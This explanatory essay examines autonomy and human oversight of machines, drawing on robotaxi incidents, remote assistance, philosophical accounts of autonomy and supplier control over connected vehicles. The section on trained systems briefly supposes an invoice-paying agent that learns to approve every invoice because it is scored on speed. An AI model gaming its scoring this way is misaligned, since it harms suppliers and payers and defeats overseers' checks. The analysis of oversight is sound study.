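In towns, hazards often appear much closer. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a nine-year-old who had hurried into the road from between stopped cars. The car had been travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At that speed it would cover 14 metres in 1.88 seconds. The car braked without human help. After the collision, a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries.

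Remote assistance cannot prevent collisions of this kind, and Waymo says in its letter that it is not designed to. Even if a vehicle in sudden danger did depend on a remote agent, a faster connection would seldom save it, because most of the delay comes from the person. Markey's office warns that "every second — or millisecond — counts" when such a vehicle needs guidance. If Waymo moved its overseas agents to the United States, a car at motorway speed would travel about 3 metres less while the agent's answer reached it, and perhaps another 3 metres less while its request reached the agent.

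For a car that has stopped in a safe place, a delay of 1.88 seconds is little more than a short wait. The main risk is that the answer is out of date when it arrives. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second moves more than 9 metres in that time, so the car must check the street again before it acts on the advice. A car stopped in a fast lane is in more danger, and every second of waiting adds to the risk of being hit from behind.

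Remote driving is more sensitive to delay because the operator steers continuously using images that are already out of date. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of delay can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. A speed limit reduces how far the car moves before a correction takes effect. With the same 1.88-second delay, a car travels about 8 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph, less than 2 metres at 2 mph, and about a third of a metre at 0.4 mph, which could still be too far in a narrow gap. It is unclear from Tesla's crash accounts whether delay contributed to any of the five collisions.

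### The school bus in Austin

Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would not act on dangerous advice. Zoox wrote in its letter that its software would not follow guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo says that it designs its cars to refuse unsafe path suggestions and that it tests this with every software release.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, acted on bad advice. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the event from video. A westbound school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

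The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

The software had stopped correctly and sent the right question, but the agent whose job was to resolve the doubt made a mistake. The software controlled the steering, brakes and accelerator throughout, so in the narrow sense it was driving. But the agent's answer appears to have settled whether the car would pass the bus. Calling that answer "advice" understates its role, because the car was waiting for it.

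The case also shows a limit to the claim that vehicles reject unsafe advice. When an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the car can refuse because its own sensors detect the cyclist. The car has a much harder time refusing a wrong answer to a question its software could not settle alone, which is where it most needs a person. If the road ahead looked clear, the bus's signals were the only reason not to proceed, and the agent had just told the car that there were no signals.

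Waymo could say that it kept its promise because the promise concerned paths, while the agent in Austin answered a question of fact. That would be little comfort to parents at the bus stop. Zoox's broader assurance is harder to reconcile with a case like this, though Zoox has a different system and was not involved in the incident.

Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated pictures. The agent was in Michigan, so the staff in the Philippines were not responsible. The NTSB has not published what the agent saw or why the answer was wrong. Its account was still preliminary in September 2026, and it had not determined a probable cause.

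One incident is enough to refute the claim that unsafe advice never gets through, but not to show how often it does. It also doesn't show that people would have done better, since five other vehicles passed the same bus. *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* (CBS News) reports that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses in Austin at least two dozen times by late January. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week without trouble and are safer around them than human drivers. The company had recalled its software over the problem a month before the incident, but in November 2026 NHTSA began to question whether the recall was effective (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

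A different rule for uncertain cases might have prevented the error. If the agent wrongly says "No", the car may drive on while a child is crossing in front of it, whereas a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait a minute unnecessarily. Waymo could therefore require a second agent to confirm a "No", or keep the car still for as long as its software rates a stop signal as likely.

### Two meanings of autonomy

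Waymo calls its driving system "fully autonomous" because the software does all the real-time driving and can reject an agent's suggestions. This is a fair description under SAE International's levels, which allow a Level 4 vehicle to receive remote advice. But Markey's office considers that cars that often get help "still rely heavily on human intervention", even if nobody steers them remotely.

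The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which facts matter. Waymo's definition concerns who controls the vehicle from moment to moment, while Markey's concerns whether the service could run without people. The companies cite their vehicles' ability to pull over after losing the connection as proof that they are safe without help. Markey's office replies that a vehicle that has to stop when the link fails depends on the link. Both points can be true, because a vehicle may be able to stop safely without the link but not finish its journey. After a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, more than 60 Waymos had to be moved out of the way.

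How well Markey's description fits depends on how often the vehicles need help, which all seven companies refused to disclose. Waymo and May Mobility treat the figures as trade secrets. May Mobility adds that companies count requests differently, so comparisons would be misleading. Waymo argues that the raw number reveals little about its software, because most requests resolve themselves before an agent answers. It also says that requests per mile have fallen.

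Waymo's objection to the raw number is reasonable, because a car that requests help early as a precaution may make more requests than a worse car that does so only when it is stuck. But Markey also asked what proportion of sessions lead to human input that changes the vehicle's driving plan. Waymo did not give a number for that either, even though the question leaves out the requests the company considers irrelevant.

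Motional came closest to giving a trend. In 2022, about 90 per cent of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that share has since fallen to about 6 per cent. The company presents this as progress in getting around obstacles, which it may well be. But the share could also fall because requests about other problems increased. If 90 of 100 requests once concerned obstacles and 90 of 1,500 do now, the share has fallen to 6 per cent while the number of requests about obstacles has stayed the same.

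Figures that Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, gave in November 2023 show how a published rate can be useful. The company had suspended its driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that the cars had received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time in complex city traffic. The company also confirmed that a car had started an assistance session about every four to five miles. The percentage makes help sound rare, but the second figure means about two sessions on a ten-mile trip. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and these figures don't show how often Waymo's cars get help today.

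We can't infer from Waymo's ratio of one agent to every 43 vehicles that its cars seldom need help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week. If its cars had asked for help as often as Cruise's, they would have sent between 800,000 and 1 million requests a week, leaving an agent 42 to 53 seconds for each. Waymo says a typical interaction lasts only seconds, so its agents could have handled even that many requests, at least if they had arrived evenly. The true rate may be far lower.

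Safety statistics also do not separate what the software achieves alone from what it achieves with help from remote staff. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, found that Waymo's vehicles crash 68 per cent less often than human drivers, as Domonoske (2026) reports in *Are robotaxis finally here?*. That is good evidence about the service as a whole, including its remote staff.

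To judge between the two readings, outsiders would need to know how many requests per mile concern driving, how many of those an agent answers before the software resolves the situation itself, and how many leave the car unable to continue without the agent's help. They would also need to know what share of the answers are wrong and how many of those the cars followed. Waymo confirms in its letter that it keeps detailed figures on requests by city and time of day, so at least part of this information already exists.

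## Is a system autonomous if people wrote its goals?

Even a robotaxi that never asked for remote help would pursue goals people gave it. The passenger picks the destination, and the developers decide in advance how the car weighs speed against caution, where it may drive and when it sends a question to staff. Some philosophers think this rules out calling the car autonomous, while many engineers think it makes no difference.

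### What developers settle before the system starts

Reaching the address is only part of a robotaxi's goal. The car should also obey traffic law, keep its passengers comfortable and stay out of other people's way, and these aims can conflict. Waymo's developers, for example, wanted the cars to remain stopped for a school bus loading children, and also to avoid holding up buses. When both aims apply, the developers' choices determine which takes priority, even if nobody has thought about that combination.

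Developers also set the operating limits, meaning the places, times and conditions in which the system may run. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down but kept going. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company changed the operating limits the same day. It used weather controls and new map data to exclude conditions in which its 3,791 driverless cars were more likely to meet a flooded high-speed road. This first response kept the cars away from floods rather than improving how they handled them, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

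### The threshold for asking a person

The third thing developers settle is when the system asks for help. A simple rule is that it should ask when

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of asking

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices and estimates a 2 per cent chance that a particular invoice is wrong. A wrong payment costs $1,000, and interrupting an accountant to check costs $5 of her time. The expected loss from paying without asking is 0.02 × $1,000 = $20, which is more than $5, so the agent should ask. It should pay without asking only if the chance of error is below $5 ÷ $1,000, or 0.5 per cent.

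Developers may never write down how much worse they consider an error than a question, but any threshold implies a ratio. Telling an agent to ask whenever it is less than 95 per cent sure makes sense only if an error is about 20 times as bad as a question.

Small changes to the numbers can reverse the result:

| Assumption | Expected saving from asking | Ask, at a cost of $5? |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.02 × 1,000 = $20 | Yes |
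| The developer counts only $200 of the loss, because the rest falls on suppliers | 0.02 × 200 = $4 | No |
| The agent is overconfident and estimates a 0.1 per cent chance of error | 0.001 × 1,000 = $1 | No |
| The accountant catches only 13.6 per cent of errors | 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.136 = $2.72 | No |

The last row corrects the simple rule's assumption that the person always catches the error. The 13.6 per cent is the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment. If the accountant were as inattentive as the testers, asking her would cost more than it saved.

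Whoever chooses the numbers therefore decides when anyone else has a say. The accountant never sees the invoices below the threshold, so she can't easily tell if the developer set it too high. The suppliers who bear part of the loss may not know that a threshold exists.

### Waymo's school bus recall

Developers keep intervening after release, as Waymo did when its cars began driving past stopped school buses in autumn 2025. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars slowed or stopped for the bus but sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its red lights or retracted its stop arm. A waiting car's software could calculate that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the rule against blocking such vehicles then made the car move.

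That rule already existed, but the cars began to misapply it because a software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that anybody decided the cars should pass a loading school bus.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then passes it, the first known case |
| October | Waymo's engineers identify the cause and develop a fix |
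| 30 October | The company's Field Safety Committee decides to release the fix ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in all 3,067 affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district demands that Waymo stop driving during school bus hours, and Waymo refuses |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board considers how often human drivers pass school buses and decides on a recall |
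| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

The recall came after the repair. Waymo owns all the cars, so it had no customers to notify and no vehicles to call in. Apart from the school district's demand, Waymo made every decision in the sequence.

It is less clear how well the fix worked. In its letter of 20 November, the Austin school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, 2025). Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student was still in the road. But Waymo was installing the fix until 17 November, so some of those five cars may not have had it yet.

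Later reports are harder to explain this way. A district official told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December, after the company said it had fixed the problem (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The count had reached 25 by March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). At least one later violation, on 12 January, happened instead because the remote agent gave a wrong answer.

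Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents behind NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry happened after Waymo said the fix was in every car. Slow installation is therefore very unlikely to explain all of them, though the fix may have corrected the fault it was meant for and left others. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, but that period includes the summer holidays.

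Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, told the Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Waymo paid the tickets, but the cars' behaviour changed only when Waymo's engineers changed the software.

The safety engineer Phil Koopman asks whether people outside a company should help decide when its fleet stops driving. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid school buses, and apparently did neither.

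Unlike Austin's school district, which could only make requests, California's Department of Motor Vehicles could give Waymo orders. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, even after corrective measures. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has solved the problem. In a July report on the same kind of failure, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that by the end of November Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, after some had entered closed freeway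 lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

### Autonomy as independence during operation

Many engineers would still call these cars autonomous. For them, a system is autonomous if it operates without human help, whoever wrote its goals. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) note that engineers and roboticists often use the word in roughly this sense.

This definition is useful because anyone with access to the records can check whether a system meets it. They can count how often staff step in. A company can use that count to work out how many people it has to employ, and a passenger can use it to find out whether she depends on them. By this definition, a Waymo car is autonomous while it drives down an ordinary street, but the car in Austin was not while it waited for an answer about the school bus. A trained coding agent becomes autonomous in running commands when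 its user switches off the permission prompts.

The test also counts very simple machines as autonomous, such as a greenhouse valve that opens and closes all night with nobody there. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* discusses an imaginary android that seems entirely human, but whose programmer stays connected to it and programs its responses from moment to moment. This android fails the test because it is not independent during operation. If the programmer instead wrote all the same responses in advance and went home, the android would behave exactly as before but pass the test.

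Calling the android autonomous is odd if autonomy means self-government, since the programmer still determines everything it does. But the programmer has left, which is crucial for someone who wants to know whether a person can step in.

### Autonomy as having goals of one's own

"Autonomous" originally described Greek cities that made their own laws. On a stricter view that keeps this meaning, a machine that carries out other people's purposes is not autonomous, however rarely they check on it.

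The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defended a graded version of this view. Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, began with two intuitions that conflict. One is that a creature is less autonomous if its surroundings dictate what it does. The other, common among builders of insect-like robots, is that a machine following a plan installed in advance is a mere puppet. She reconciled them by treating autonomy as a matter of degree with three dimensions:

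- how far behaviour depends on inner mechanisms shaped by the creature's past, and not just on what is in front of it
- how far the creature generated those mechanisms itself instead of having them imposed from outside
- how far it can reflect on those mechanisms or change them to suit the situation.

A robotaxi does fairly well on the first dimension, because it tracks other road users over time and plans ahead. It does badly on the second, because Waymo supplied its driving software. The school bus case suggests that it also does badly on the third. The cars could not recognise that their rule against blocking buses was producing bad results and revise it, so engineers had to.

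A trained AI agent does better on the third dimension, at least within a task, because it can criticise its own plan, drop it and write another. But the user normally sets the purpose of the work, and the developer controls the training that shaped how the agent pursues it.

A more demanding version of the view links goals to the needs of a body. An animal has to keep itself alive, so hunger and injury matter to it whatever anyone else wants. On this view, a robotaxi's flat battery matters to Waymo and the passenger but not to the car. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, describes sceptical philosophers who go further and doubt that any artefact, however complicated, could act of its own accord.

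The main difficulty for all these versions is that people's goals also come from outside. Evolution, parents and schools shape what people want, and nobody chooses their first goals. If an outside origin ruled out autonomy, no person would be autonomous either. Boden's third dimension offers an answer, because people can examine the goals they inherited and give some up. But a machine that learned to do the same would also have a claim to autonomy, even though people built it.

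### Autonomy as a relation

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi argued in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) that autonomy is a relation. A system is autonomous from something, such as its surroundings or another agent, and with respect to some goal or action. Under his strict condition for autonomy in goals, an agent adopts someone else's goal only if doing so serves a goal it already has. An employee who works for pay meets this condition, but a robotaxi does not, because it does not accept a destination to get something else it wants.

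In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues rejected the idea that autonomy is a single quantity that machines have more or less of, and distinguished self-directedness from self-sufficiency. They also thought the phrase "autonomous system" was misleading, because no machine or person can act competently in every task and situation without help.

On the relational account, a robotaxi is autonomous from its passenger in changing lanes, but not from Waymo's engineers in how it ranks its rules or from California's regulators in whether it may use a freeway. Likewise, a coding agent in auto mode is autonomous from its user in choosing most commands, but not from Anthropic.

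For questions of human control, this list of relations is more useful than a verdict on whether a system is autonomous, because it shows who can change what the system does. The engineers' definition covers only one of the relations, independence from people during operation. Critics can object that the list avoids the question of whether a robotaxi is really autonomous, since it does not show whether any of the goals belong to the car.

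### When nobody writes the behaviour line by line

People can write a system's goals down directly, but developers of a trained system write much less of its behaviour themselves. They choose a model, a collection of examples or practice tasks, and a way of scoring results. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the score. A large language model has billions of these numbers, and no person chooses them individually.

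Boden described an early case in which researchers simulated insect-like robots whose control networks evolved over many generations, each based on the more successful designs from the last. If a robot did not need its whiskers for the task, the network could lose its links to them, and the eyes could take over the freed units. The researchers chose the task and the measure of success, but they did not decide to disconnect the whiskers.

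Training makes the developers' influence less direct. They specify what they want through examples and scores, and the system may learn something else that scores equally well. For example, an invoice agent that practises only on correct invoices and earns points for speed may learn to approve everything, and nobody will notice until a false invoice arrives.

Such a fault is also harder to find and fix. Waymo's engineers could trace the school bus problem to an interaction between a rule and a prediction method. A trained model may contain no readable rule, so its developers have to use tests to infer what it has learned, and tests can miss rare situations. Koopman expects rare road rules to be difficult for systems that learn the whole driving task from data. For instance, a stop sign on a school bus means something different from one on a post. He does not claim that this difficulty caused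 Waymo's violations. When developers cannot correct a fault directly, they can retrain the model or, as Waymo did after the flood, restrict where it operates.

People still choose the data used to train a system, how it is scored and when it is released. The trained system's behaviour is less like a list of instructions, but the developers still designed the training that shaped it. It is not clear that training gives the system goals of its own.

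### The responsibility gap

It may seem unfair to blame developers for behaviour they did not choose and could not have predicted. The philosopher Andreas Matthias developed this worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. The manufacturer or operator of an ordinary machine usually meets this condition. But a machine that keeps learning can change its behaviour during use in ways that neither can predict, even in principle, so nobody has enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

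One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing exactly how it will turn out. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will bite, but she is still to blame. Similarly, a company that releases a system it cannot fully predict is responsible for that decision. This argument works well when the kind of harm is foreseeable, but less well when a careful developer's system fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed.

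In the Waymo case, the difference mattered within two months, even though the known fault did not come from a machine that learned on the road. Waymo may not have foreseen that one of its cars would pass a school bus as it did on 22 September 2025. By 20 November, the company knew about the violations and refused to pause during school bus hours. Even if nobody deserved blame for the first event, identifiable people later decided to keep the cars driving.

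Deborah Johnson gave a different reply in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), arguing that technology alone does not create a gap, because people decide how to assign responsibility for it and can do so before anything goes wrong. For example, a company could name the person who must answer for each release. Matthias could respond that blaming that person would still be unfair if she had no real control. Requiring her to explain the failure and put it right would be easier to justify, because that duty does not depend on her having done wrong.

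In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that designers should prevent the gap. They say a system should respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned, such as the safety of children near a bus. Its actions should also be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities and her own moral responsibility for it. This standard is hard to meet with trained systems, because a person can approve a release without understanding what the model has learned. Who must pay compensation is a separate legal question, since the law can make a company liable even if nobody was to blame.

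### How far AI developers still depend on programmers

AI systems now write much of the software used to build their successors, which may weaken the claim that people write AI systems' goals. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its shared software in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025.

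The share of code an agent writes is a poor measure of control. If a programmer asks for a new function, receives 950 lines from the agent and adds 50 herself, the agent has written 95 per cent of the code, but she decided what the function should do. She may also have rejected two earlier versions that the total doesn't include.

In a September 2026 post about the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic says that none of the work it measured was fully autonomous.

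Anthropic produced these figures about a product it sells, and it used its own models to make the research ratings. If the ratings are roughly right, a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months would still be a large change. On the relational account, Claude has become more autonomous from Anthropic's programmers in writing code and, to a smaller extent, in leading research. The figures do not show that it has become autonomous from the company in choosing what the research is for.

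## What does an autonomous system need to keep running, and who can cut it off?

Claude may write most of Anthropic's new code, but it cannot run without electricity, computer chips and people to maintain both. A robotaxi that needs no advice on the road still needs somebody to charge it and change its tyres. These needs matter for control because whoever supplies something a machine needs may be able to stop the machine by withholding it.

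### What a robotaxi fleet consumes

Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes the remote agents as a relatively small part of the staff who support the cars. Mechanics repair the vehicles, electricians build and maintain the chargers, and builders construct the depots. Others prepare the cars for passengers, guard the sites, manage the buildings and drive the cars to validate the technology.

The table lists the main things such a fleet needs, with the likely first effect of losing each one.

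| What the fleet needs | Who provides it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The power company, through the fleet's chargers | Cars run until their batteries are empty |
| Depots, cleaning and repairs | The company and its contractors | Cars drop out of service one by one |
| Mobile network | Telephone companies | Cars should find a place to pull over |
| Remote assistance | The company's staff and contractors | Cars that are waiting for an answer stay where they are |
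| Maps and software updates | The company | Cars drive on with old information and known faults |
| Servers that assign trips | The company or a cloud provider | Cars get no new passengers |
| Permission to use the roads | State regulators | Cars must leave the roads concerned |

Electricity is the easiest of these to estimate. Waymo's roughly 3,000 cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, or about 190 miles (300 km) per car per day. If a car uses 0.25 kilowatt-hours per kilometre, including its computers, it needs about 75 kilowatt-hours a day, which is most of a large electric car's battery. Two square metres of solar panels on the roof might collect 1.6 kilowatt-hours on a sunny day, enough for about 6 km.

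A car that cannot reach its charger eventually stops. On 4 July 2026, the traffic around San Francisco's fireworks was so bad that some Waymo cars ran out of power, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). The company's roadside crew and tow trucks had to clear them away.

Some research robots gather their own energy, but they do much less with it. Ioannis Ieropoulos and colleagues in Bristol built a series of small robots that run on food. In EcoBot-II, which they described in 2005, bacteria break down dead flies and release electrons, which slowly charge the robot's capacitors. The robot could creep towards light, measure the temperature and transmit the reading, with long pauses to recharge. Its successor, EcoBot-III, also collected its own food and water and got rid of its waste.

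NASA's solar-powered rover Opportunity explored Mars for over 14 years on a mission planned for three months, until a dust storm in 2018 blocked the sunlight it needed. It was largely self-sufficient in energy but not very self-directed, because engineers on Earth chose where it went. By contrast, a robotaxi makes thousands of driving decisions a day but has to return to a depot to keep running.

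### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. As a precaution, a car may also ask a remote agent to confirm that it can proceed, and it waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a timeline of the day.

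| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 | Signals go dark in places, and the cars cross them without notable problems |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level, and answers take longer |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up its efforts to park cars or call them back |
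| Next day | Waymo resumes the service, except where the power is still out |

The software handled most of the junctions. Waymo's public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests created a backlog, and some cars waited at junctions, adding to the congestion.

According to Waymo's filing, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, but only 829 cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., an average of nearly two stops per car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority therefore overstates the number of cars when it reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives a similar figure. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96 per cent of cases,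 and people had to retrieve it in the remaining 60 or so.

A dispatcher for the city's emergency line spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority found that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

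According to Waymo, the connection between the cars and the agents worked, but the company had too few people to answer promptly. Before Waymo explained this, experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the mobile network had failed and cut the cars off from the agents. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars might have rejected everything the agents suggested, or that more requests might have come in than the agents could handle. Waymo's account supports the second of his explanations. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

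### How the queue grows

A company can have plenty of remote agents for an ordinary day and far too few for a blackout. Suppose it has 1,000 cars and 20 agents, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. Together, the agents can answer 40 requests a minute.

| How often each car needs an answer | Requests per minute | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Once an hour | 17 | The agents are busy 42 per cent of the time |
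| Every 25 minutes | 40 | The agents keep up only if requests arrive evenly |
| Every 10 minutes | 100 | The queue grows by 60 a minute at first |

In the last case the queue grows more and more slowly, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send another request. About 380 cars are waiting after ten minutes and about 570 after half an hour. The queue levels off at 600, when the 400 cars still driving send 40 requests a minute, as many as the agents can answer. Each car then drives for ten minutes and waits for fifteen. More than half of the fleet is standing still because the cars need help six times as often as usual.

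This can get worse on real streets, because a stopped car blocks others, which may then need help too. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Agents who answer requests in the order they arrive may spend their time on a car that cannot move until someone frees the one in front.

The company in the example could hire 30 more agents, who would have little to do on most days, or reduce how often its cars request help. Waymo did some of both but gave more detail about reducing requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context at dark signals and reduces their requests. It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests so that staff can respond earlier. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but would not give numbers.

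The change makes the cars more self-sufficient but removes some human checks. Waymo introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was small. If a car now misjudges a dark junction, an agent is less likely to see the mistake before the car moves. Waymo has not reported how often the agents' answers prevented a dangerous crossing, so outsiders can't judge whether the greater self-sufficiency is worth the loss of those checks.

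Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, would rather make human help more reliable. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), she calls for federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman wants companies to prove that they can handle an earthquake, which could knock out the mobile network as well as the traffic lights and make extra agents useless.

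In Smith's view, a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not is arguably Level 3, not Level 4, because it is neither continuing to drive safely nor in a minimal risk condition. If so, the blackout exposed a gap in the cars' driving ability as well as a shortage of staff.

Human drivers also struggled that day, but they did not all depend on the same small group of people. Waymo's cars run the same software, so an unusual event can leave many of them uncertain how to proceed at the same time. The fix for dark signals did not prevent the jam on 4 July. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company paused its service there again in November 2026 after cars stopped in flooded streets.

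### Who can take the cars off the road?

During the blackout, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, heard that Waymo cars were blocking emergency vehicles. He told reporters that he called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road immediately, and that the company complied. He could only ask, because state agencies regulate the cars. After the fireworks in July, he wrote to California's transportation secretary calling for stricter standards, but KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) notes that he has little authority to set them, even in his own city.

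California's Department of Motor Vehicles has more power. Its freeway ban in November applied only in California, but Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in its other cities on the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company kept testing on freeways outside California with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo needs permission to use the road, and California's decision to withhold it on freeways affected service in places where the state has no authority.

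### Suppliers with a key to the machine

A company that buys a machine may not be the only one able to switch it off. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, isolated from outside signals, to see who could reach their systems. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the newer bus, from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, could receive software updates over a mobile network, while the older one, from the Dutch manufacturer VDL, could not. Through the same connection Yutong had access to the control system for the battery and power supply, so in theory it could stop the bus or make it unusable.

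Yutong denies this. In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company calls remote control "technically impossible" because the communications unit has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and says updates require the operator's approval. This does not fully answer Ruter's finding, because a bus without power stops even if nobody can control its motor or brakes remotely. However, in its published findings, Ruter describes what Yutong could do in theory. It does not report that the testers stopped a bus this way or that there was any sign Yutong had tried to.

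The risk extends beyond one country's buses. A manager at Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, said that any electric bus or car can in principle be deactivated remotely if its software is online (Thubron, 2025, *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down*). By September 2026, Movia was planning to tighten its own security (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026, *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*).

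These buses have human drivers who make every decision on the road, but a driver can't keep a bus running if a company in another country cuts the power. Ruter is building firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals so that its staff can inspect updates before they reach a bus. It chose this over disconnecting the buses, which would also block repairs to their software. Ruter found the work fairly easy because the Yutong bus has only one channel between its critical systems and the outside world. It expects later models to be harder to protect, as their systems become more integrated and take over more of the driving.

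A supplier can also stop a machine without wanting to. Embodied, an American company, sold Moxie, a talking robot for children that relied on the company's servers. In December 2024 Embodied ran out of money after an investor withdrew. Its *Closing FAQs* told customers that Moxie would stop working when the servers shut down, probably within days, and that the cloud services could not be replicated locally.

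That turned out to be at least partly wrong. A few weeks later, Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* announced software that let owners run the robot from a computer at home. They had to install an update and set up the software before the servers closed at the end of January, without technical support from the company. The robot therefore depended on its maker largely because Embodied had chosen to design it that way.

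Buyers often cannot tell how long an internet-connected product will keep working. US Federal Trade Commission staff looked into 184 such products, from hearing aids to door locks, and found that nearly 89 per cent of manufacturers did not clearly state how long they would provide software updates. The FTC warns that without updates a product may lose functions, become insecure or stop working.

### When an enemy cuts the link

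In Ukraine, both sides jam radio signals to stop each other's drones. Many are small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target by watching video from an onboard camera. If jamming breaks the link, the pilot can no longer see or steer, and the drone usually misses.

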